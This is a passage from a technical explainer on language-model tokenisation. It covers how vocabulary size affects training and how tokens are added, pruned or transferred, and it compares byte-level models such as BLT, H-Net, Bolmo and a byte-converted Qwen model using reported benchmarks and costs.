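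This improvement can't be due to common words becoming single tokens, because over 95% of the 2,500 most frequent words were already single tokens with a vocabulary of 24,000 entries. Chung and Kim argue that a larger vocabulary simplifies the text as a whole and concentrates learning on the most frequent tokens. But while the layers stayed the same size, the larger vocabularies had larger matrices, which may have contributed to the improvement.

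The head start that Schaeffer and Koyejo found is an unlikely explanation. On the same text, loss per word and bits per byte rank tokenisers in the same order, and on similar English web text, untrained models scored worse as the vocabulary grew beyond 24,000 entries. Any head start would therefore have put the larger vocabularies at a disadvantage.

Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the advantage of a large vocabulary disappears with more training. They compared Llama 3's tokeniser with the version that had 90% of its entries disabled, choosing the best model size for each training budget:

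| Training computation (operations) | Full vocabulary, bits per byte | 10% of the vocabulary, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0635 | 1.0819 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.9461 | 0.9554 |
| 10²¹ | 0.8659 | 0.8665 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8479 | 0.8466 |

The reversal in the last row is tiny. Limisiewicz and colleagues rely instead on the trend across all their runs, in which the best number of bytes per token falls as the training budget grows. The reduced version also kept the full-sized matrices, so it didn't save the computation that a truly smaller vocabulary would.

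These results are compatible with those of Chung and Kim, whose 450-million-parameter model used only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that budget, Limisiewicz and colleagues also found the full vocabulary better. The conflict with Tao and colleagues is harder to resolve, because they recommend larger vocabularies for larger models, while Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend shorter tokens for larger training budgets. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that neither study explains the disagreement.

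The vocabulary that needs the least compute in training may not be the best choice for a model that many people will use. Limisiewicz and colleagues advise using longer tokens than their training results favour if the cost of running the model matters, because longer tokens reduce the number needed for every user's text.

They also recommend choosing the amount of training text in bytes. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but the best number of tokens changes with the tokeniser. In their experiments on English, the best amount stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that is 60 gigabytes of text, or about 13 billion tokens with Llama 3's tokeniser and 10 billion with SuperBPE's.

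The best token length also differs between languages. In models trained on one language each, it was 3.71 bytes for English, 5.67 for Russian and 8.09 for Hindi. After adjusting for the longer UTF-8 encodings of Russian and Hindi, the same content was best split into about 1.3 times as many tokens in Russian as in English, and 1.2 times as many in Hindi. Models may therefore train well even when some languages use more tokens than others, but these results would not justify the almost two tokens per letter that Llama 4 uses for Oriya.

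## Replacing the vocabulary or reading bytes directly

A developer whose trained model has an unsuitable vocabulary can add tokens, remove them, or move the model to a different tokeniser without starting again. A more radical choice is to give up learned tokens and have the model read and write bytes.

### Adding tokens

To add the token "lowest" to the toy vocabulary, a developer must give the tokeniser a way to produce it and add a new row to both the embedding matrix and the output matrix. A random embedding would give the model as little information as the embedding of an under-trained token, so developers often start with the average of the embeddings of the old pieces, here "low" and "est". This works less well when the pieces mean little by themselves. For example, if "northeastern" was split into n-ort-he-astern, the average contains hardly any information about a direction. FOCUS,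 a method that Dobler and de Melo published in 2023, instead combines the embeddings of existing tokens that are used in similar ways to the new one.

The new output row should not disturb the model's other predictions. A row of zeros is risky because its score is always 0, which could be the highest score if all the others are negative. The average of all existing output rows is safer. The new token's score is then the average of the old scores, and since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials,

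$$e^{\bar z}\le\frac{1}{V}\sum_j e^{z_j}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{new}}\le\frac{1}{V+1}$$

In the four-word example, the average row is (0.5, 0.5) and the new token's score is 1.5. The new token's probability is 13%, below the limit of 20%, so the four old words each keep 87% of their former probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new token's probability could not exceed 0.001%.

That protects the old predictions, but the model still has to learn when to write the new token. Until further training changes this, it will keep writing low-est. The layers also have to adapt to receiving one vector for a word they used to assemble from two. If the new token is rare in the additional training text, it remains under-trained.

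In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) extended the vocabulary of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 200,000 and then 400,000 entries. They added SuperBPE tokens, set their embeddings with FOCUS and trained the model further. The model kept most of its performance while covering more text per step. But somewhere between the two sizes, the computation needed to score every token in the vocabulary began to outweigh the savings from shorter sequences.

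### Removing tokens

Conventional pruning deletes rare tokens from the tokeniser and both matrices, so the tokeniser has to split text that used those tokens into other pieces. VocabTailor, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by limiting only the output. They compared the two approaches on several small models.

| Task | Original model | Conventional pruning | VocabTailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion (correct) | 54.1% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
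| Mathematics problems (correct) | 88.4% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Finding answers in a text (F1) | 38.4 | 2.6 | 62.7 |

In code completion, conventional pruning kept 78% of the vocabulary, while VocabTailor kept 11%. Another test left the input unchanged and limited the output to a list as large as the pruned vocabulary, plus the tokens in the prompt. Accuracy stayed at 54.1%, so nearly all the accuracy loss from conventional pruning came from changing how the model received its input.

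The gain in the last row is large because the answers were passages from the text, and VocabTailor let the model write only tokens that occurred in the prompt, 105 on average. The model had little room to depart from the text, so the gain is not evidence that it understood the questions better.

To build the fixed part of the output list, the program collects tokens from sample answers, leaves out those that also occur in the prompts, and removes tokens from unrelated scripts. It then drops the rarest tokens until a chosen share of the samples, usually 1%, might be missing a required token. With that share set to 10%, the list for code shrank to 2.5% of the vocabulary and accuracy was still 52.3%.

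The memory saving is useful, but the first token takes longer to arrive. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, peak graphics memory fell from 1.17 to 0.91 gigabytes. On a small Jetson computer, the wait for the first token rose from 4 to 21 milliseconds.

### Moving a model to another tokeniser

Replacing the whole vocabulary requires a new embedding for every token that the old vocabulary lacks. Zero-shot tokeniser transfer, which Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić proposed in 2024, trains a second network to predict these embeddings. The network learns from many tokenisers, so it can supply embeddings for one it was not trained on.

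Later methods use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". Here the teacher is the original model and the student is a copy with the new tokeniser. They can't compare probabilities token by token, but they can compare them over a stretch of text that both tokenisers cut at the same places:

1. Both models process the same text.
2. For each shared stretch, the program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in it.
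3. Training adjusts the student to bring its product closer to the teacher's.

If the teacher gives "low" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "est" 0.6, the product is 0.3, so a student that has "lowest" as a single token should give it a probability of about 0.3. The match is only approximate because a token also carries information about what follows, as in the partial token problem.

The published results are mixed. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Singh and others that used bytes as a common interface between tokenisers and found consistent gains hard to obtain in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The text used for the transfer can also matter as much as the method. In the paper's own distillation trials, training on prompts written by other people raised bits per byte by 26% on code and 16% on English, but this damage disappeared when training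 used only replies the model had generated itself.

### From plain bytes to learned groups

Google's ByT5, the simplest byte-level design, takes bytes as input, processes every byte separately in every layer, and outputs bytes. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding*, credit it with strong multilingual performance and robustness to noisy text. Its disadvantage is its long sequences.

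Later designs, such as Dauncey and Wattenhofer's, therefore group the bytes inside the model. A small encoder and a small decoder handle the individual bytes, and the large part between them processes one vector for each group (often called a patch).

| Model | What the large part processes | What sets the boundaries | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Single bytes | Nothing, since it does no grouping | Bytes |
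| Byte Latent Transformer | Groups of bytes | A separate small model's uncertainty | Bytes |
| H-Net | Groups of bytes | A component trained with the model | Bytes |
| Bolmo | Groups of bytes | A component trained to imitate a subword tokeniser | Bytes, each with or without a boundary |

In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a small language model estimates the entropy of the next byte at every position. A new group begins where the entropy is high, and predictable bytes join the current group. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the first letter of "Tokyo" may be hard to predict, but the letters after "Tok" are easy. BLT can use one step of its large network for several easy bytes and more steps for a difficult passage. BLT also learns vectors for short sequences of bytes, so each byte's input reflects the bytes just before it.

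H-Net needs no separate model to find boundaries. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and calculates a boundary score:

$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{q_t\cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

Here q_t and k_{t−1} are learned transformations of the vectors for the current and previous bytes. The score is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score starts a new group. H-Net also uses the scores to blend the vectors of neighbouring groups, so a small change in a score has a small effect on the predictions. This lets training move the boundaries without the trial and error of Dauncey and Wattenhofer's method.

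Minixhofer and colleagues reported in 2025 that BLT and H-Net both matched subword models trained with the same total computation. Yet all leading language models still used subwords at the time. They suggest that developers usually compare byte models with subword models they have trained themselves, while the best subword models also benefit from constant improvements in data and training methods. A team starting from scratch has to reproduce all of these improvements.

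### Bolmo: converting a subword model in two stages

Bolmo avoids that problem by starting with a subword model that has already been trained. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B into Bolmo 7B, which has 7.63 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 1B into Bolmo 1B, which has 1.47 billion. Both keep the original model's layers as their large middle part.

For this to work, the byte groups have to resemble the tokens those layers were trained on. This is difficult for a component that reads only earlier text, because BPE's boundaries depend on later characters. After " Wor", the tokeniser places a boundary if the next character is "!", but not if the next letters are "ld". Bolmo's boundary component therefore reads one byte ahead, which is enough to match more than 99% of the tokeniser's decisions.

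The next byte isn't available when the model is generating text, so the decoder predicts the boundary along with the byte. It chooses among 512 options, which are the 256 byte values with and without a boundary after them. This also allows an exact comparison with the subword model. Suppose the subword model gives the token "low" a probability of 0.3. Bolmo matches it if "l" has a probability of 0.5, "o" then has 0.8, and "w" with a boundary has 0.75, because their product is also 0.3. The decoder can still choose "w" without a boundary for longer tokens.

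The conversion has two stages:

1. The original layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to imitate the tokeniser and the two matrices. The boundaries must match the tokeniser's, the vectors for the groups must have the same effect as the original embeddings after four layers, and each group must get the same probability as the original token. This stage uses 9.8 billion tokens of text, or about 43 billion bytes.
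2. All the parameters train together on 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 billion bytes, so that the original layers can learn to use the extra detail.

Minixhofer and colleagues estimated that the process takes less than 1% of a typical training budget. Skipping the first stage gave somewhat worse results, but the gap narrowed as training continued.

| Average score | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B |
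|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

Bolmo scores close to Olmo 3 on most tests, though not on mathematics. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training, since Olmo 3 also scored lower after further training on the same data. Bolmo's higher programming average comes from tests that allow 16 attempts. On the first attempt at HumanEval, Bolmo solved 40.6% of the problems and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%.

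Bolmo's gain on character tasks comes partly from its training text, which included 75 million tokens of exercises similar to those in CUTE, one of the two character tests. BLT and two other byte models without this conversion scored lower than Olmo 3, so reading bytes does not guarantee good spelling. But Bolmo also beat a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same exercises, which is better evidence that access to bytes helps.

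The smaller model shows a similar pattern. Bolmo 1B scored 60.0% on CUTE, compared with 27.5% for its source model, but only 37.2% on MMLU, compared with 40.4%. It averaged 58.2 over 22 tests, and its source model averaged 58.3. The two H-Net models in the comparison averaged 52.5 and 53.2.

A converted model can also reuse later training of the original. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 further trained to follow instructions, calculated how that training had changed its layers, and added the same changes to Bolmo. Without any more training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the subword version. The method may fail for models whose further training also depends on changes to the embeddings.

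At its original group length, Bolmo generates text more slowly than Olmo 3, but it becomes faster at about 6.6 bytes per group. Developers can train Bolmo to use these longer groups, with some loss of accuracy. Longer groups don't enlarge the output layer, whereas longer tokens would require a larger vocabulary and therefore a larger output layer.

### One token per byte at 27 billion parameters

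In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang and colleagues converted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B into a model that runs all its layers for every byte, without grouping bytes together.

Part of the motive was that the original tokeniser split Chinese text into short pieces. On Chinese Wikipedia, its tokens averaged 3.84 bytes, or about 1.3 typical Chinese characters, and 64% of them were single characters. Its English tokens averaged 4.35 bytes.

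Changing the vocabulary was easy because byte-level BPE already includes all 256 bytes. The researchers deleted every merged token and kept the bytes and some special tokens, which reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The embedding and output matrices shrank from about 1.27 billion numbers each to 2 million. The limit on predictions described by Yang and colleagues also disappears, because the final state has 5,120 numbers, more than the 384 scores computed from it.

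But the model had rarely used those byte embeddings. The original tokeniser encoded 99.4% of Chinese characters without falling back on bytes. Before further training, the converted model needed 3.02 bits per byte on Chinese, up from 0.78 for the original model, and 4.43 on English, up from 0.59.

Training took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors, or about 1,430 processor-hours. The model processed 7.08 gigabytes of text, of which 4.77 gigabytes counted towards the loss. It trained first on dictionaries of Chinese characters and words, mixed with general conversations, and then on Wikipedia articles mixed with more such conversations. The original model had generated the dictionary entries and conversations, some from existing reference data. Generating them took roughly 760 more processor-hours on the team's own machines, plus work by outside services.

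English recovered within 100 training steps, while Chinese needed nearly the whole programme. After the first stage, the model could explain technical terms when asked in English but translated none of 12 English terms into Chinese, so it had kept the knowledge but lost the connection between Chinese words and their meanings. It translated all 12 correctly during the second stage.

| Test | Original | Byte model | Original, with reasoning | Byte model, with reasoning |
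|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 92.8% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.4% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9% | 76.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
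| CUTE (English characters) | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| New test of Chinese characters | 54.4% | 64.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The differences in harder mathematics, programming and general knowledge are within the margin of error, but the losses on Chinese exams exceed it. On character tasks, the byte model's advantage nearly disappears when both models can reason before answering, because the original model can then write the characters out separately.

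The byte model became better at manipulating Chinese characters but worse at recalling facts about them. Without reasoning, its accuracy at swapping characters rose from 13.0% to 50.5%, while its accuracy at choosing a character with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. It also became worse at giving the number of strokes in a character, and reasoning did not help. With reasoning, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 69% for the original model. Some of this information was probably in the embeddings of the deleted character tokens, so the model would have to relearn it from the bytes.

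### The cost of writing one byte at a time

On the same graphics processor, the original Qwen model and its byte version both ran at 23 to 24 steps per second. The original wrote 33.1 Chinese characters or 115.4 English characters per second, while the byte model wrote 7.7 or 24.3. With a Chinese prompt of 65,536 bytes, the wait for the first token rose from 4.5 seconds with the original to 29.6 with the byte model. That is about twice the increase expected from the longer sequence, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to software that is not yet well adapted to byte models.

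Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost speed. A small added component proposes several bytes, and the main model checks them together. Because the later bytes of a character are often easy to predict, the main model accepted an average of 5.7 bytes at a time. On other hardware, this made a single conversation about 3.3 times faster, which would bring the byte model to roughly 70% to 80% of the original model's speed in Chinese.

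Models that write bytes also make errors that subword models rarely make. Randomly choosing a byte partway through a character can produce a different character or an invalid sequence. Software can block bytes that would break UTF-8, but it can't detect when a valid character is the wrong one. Common repetition penalties don't work either, because they make recently used tokens less likely, and almost every common byte has been used recently. The researchers found repeated sequences of eight units in 46% of the model's answers.

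The researchers report a single training run and have not released the model. Their result shows that a large model can still function after nearly all of its vocabulary is removed, but an independent test would be needed to establish how reliably this works.

### Equal parameters or equal computation

Whether bytes or subwords are better for a new model depends on what the comparison holds constant. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models with the same basic architecture, using a subword vocabulary of 49,152 entries. They tried different model sizes at several training budgets and estimated the best size for each budget.

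The byte models had a lower loss in bits per byte than subword models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. A byte model takes about four times as many steps to read the same text, so it does more computation with each parameter. For a fixed amount of training computation, the best byte model was smaller than the best subword model and was trained on between 1.5 and about 3 times as much text per parameter.

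The comparison does not isolate the effect of bytes, because the byte models had two advantages. They received extra vectors for short byte sequences, as in BLT. For the first 30% of training, they also used token superposition, which averages the embeddings of four neighbouring tokens and predicts the next four as a group. This covers four times as much text per step, so the models processed 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 = 1.9 times as much text overall. In separate tests, these methods also improved subword models, but by less.

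Another experiment supports the explanation that the gain comes from extra computation. When a subword model passed the text through its layers four times, it closed most of the gap with the byte models in bits per byte and answered questions better than they did. A subword model can therefore get much of the benefit of a longer sequence by doing more computation on each token.

The byte models kept a large lead on character tasks. With 1 billion parameters, they scored 99.6% on CUTE, against 76.4% for subword models. Even the smallest byte model scored 99.2%, against 78.6% for Bolmo 7B. Training or testing must have differed between the studies, so the scores can only be compared within each study.

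Wang and colleagues also found signs that byte models group bytes on their own. When one model copied a string of English words without spaces, some middle layers repeatedly attended to positions near the ends of words. The researchers then averaged the vectors within groups of about four bytes for seven of the model's 28 layers. Performance hardly changed, although the model had never trained with such groups. The same averaging seriously harmed a subword model, but its tokens already cover several bytes, so averaging them discards more information.

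Speculative decoding reportedly gets 3.4 times as many tokens accepted with byte models as with subword models. But each token in a byte model is a single byte, so if a subword covers about four bytes, the accepted text is slightly shorter.

### Which advantages of subwords matter

In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) tried to find out what byte models lack by giving them one feature of subwords at a time. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on English educational text and compared their loss on new text with that of an ordinary byte model.

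| Feature of subwords | How the experiment imitated it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More text per step | Add up the embeddings of four bytes at a time | Large improvement |
| Known boundaries | Mark where each subword starts or ends | Large improvement |
| Distances counted in subwords | Give all bytes in a subword the same position | Helps only while present |
| More input parameters | Add about 70 million numbers for sequences of bytes | Small improvement |
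| Loss averaged per subword | Change how the loss is weighted | Very little |
| Prediction of whole subwords | Train the model to predict the next subword | Worse |

In the first experiment, the model returned to ordinary bytes after 50,000 steps. It soon overtook the model that had read single bytes throughout, and it kept its lead. Token superposition uses the same idea, and both studies suggest that much of the advantage of subwords comes from reading more text for the same computation.

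The boundary experiments need more careful interpretation because a marker at the end of a subword partly gives away the next byte, which is often a space. The model did much better with these markers, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed them. Markers at the start of a subword reveal nothing about later bytes. They helped less at first, but the model still did better after they were removed, so it had learned something lasting about how text is structured.

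These results are for one model size, and most of the changes lasted only 50,000 steps. Extra input parameters helped more in a model with 68 million parameters. Whole-subword prediction failed in a model that still read bytes, so the result does not show that subword models have a poor training objective.

### UTF-8 is also a fixed vocabulary

Minixhofer and colleagues object to calling byte models "tokeniser-free", arguing that UTF-8 is the tokeniser and the 256 byte values are its vocabulary. UTF-8's designers also chose these units before any model was trained, and the units suit some scripts better than others. A plain byte model has no merges to offset UTF-8's longer encoding of Hindi, so it takes many more steps to write a text in Hindi than in English. Switching from Llama 4's tokeniser to bytes would lengthen Oriya sequences less, because that tokeniser already cuts Oriya into very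 short pieces.

Grouping can shorten these sequences, but it has its own biases. BLT's small model will probably predict a language poorly if its training text contained little of it, and so will cut that language into short groups. Bolmo learns its boundaries from Olmo's BPE tokeniser. It also keeps Olmo's embedding matrix, and adds to each byte's vector the embedding of the longest subword that ends at that byte. Minixhofer and colleagues say a larger encoder could replace this matrix, but keeping it is more efficient.

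A complete set of bytes also doesn't guarantee that a model can use every language. Zhang and colleagues tested the converted Qwen model in 22 languages after further training in only Chinese and English. It copied a sentence correctly in all 22, but without reasoning, it named the right capital city in only 13, while the original model did so in all 22. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". The test is rough because it used only one sentence of each kind per language, but it suggests that the model could handle the bytes and had lost some of its ability to write the languages.

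Even a byte vocabulary can contain under-trained entries, because some byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. The two encodings of "café" also remain different sequences unless the software normalises the text first.
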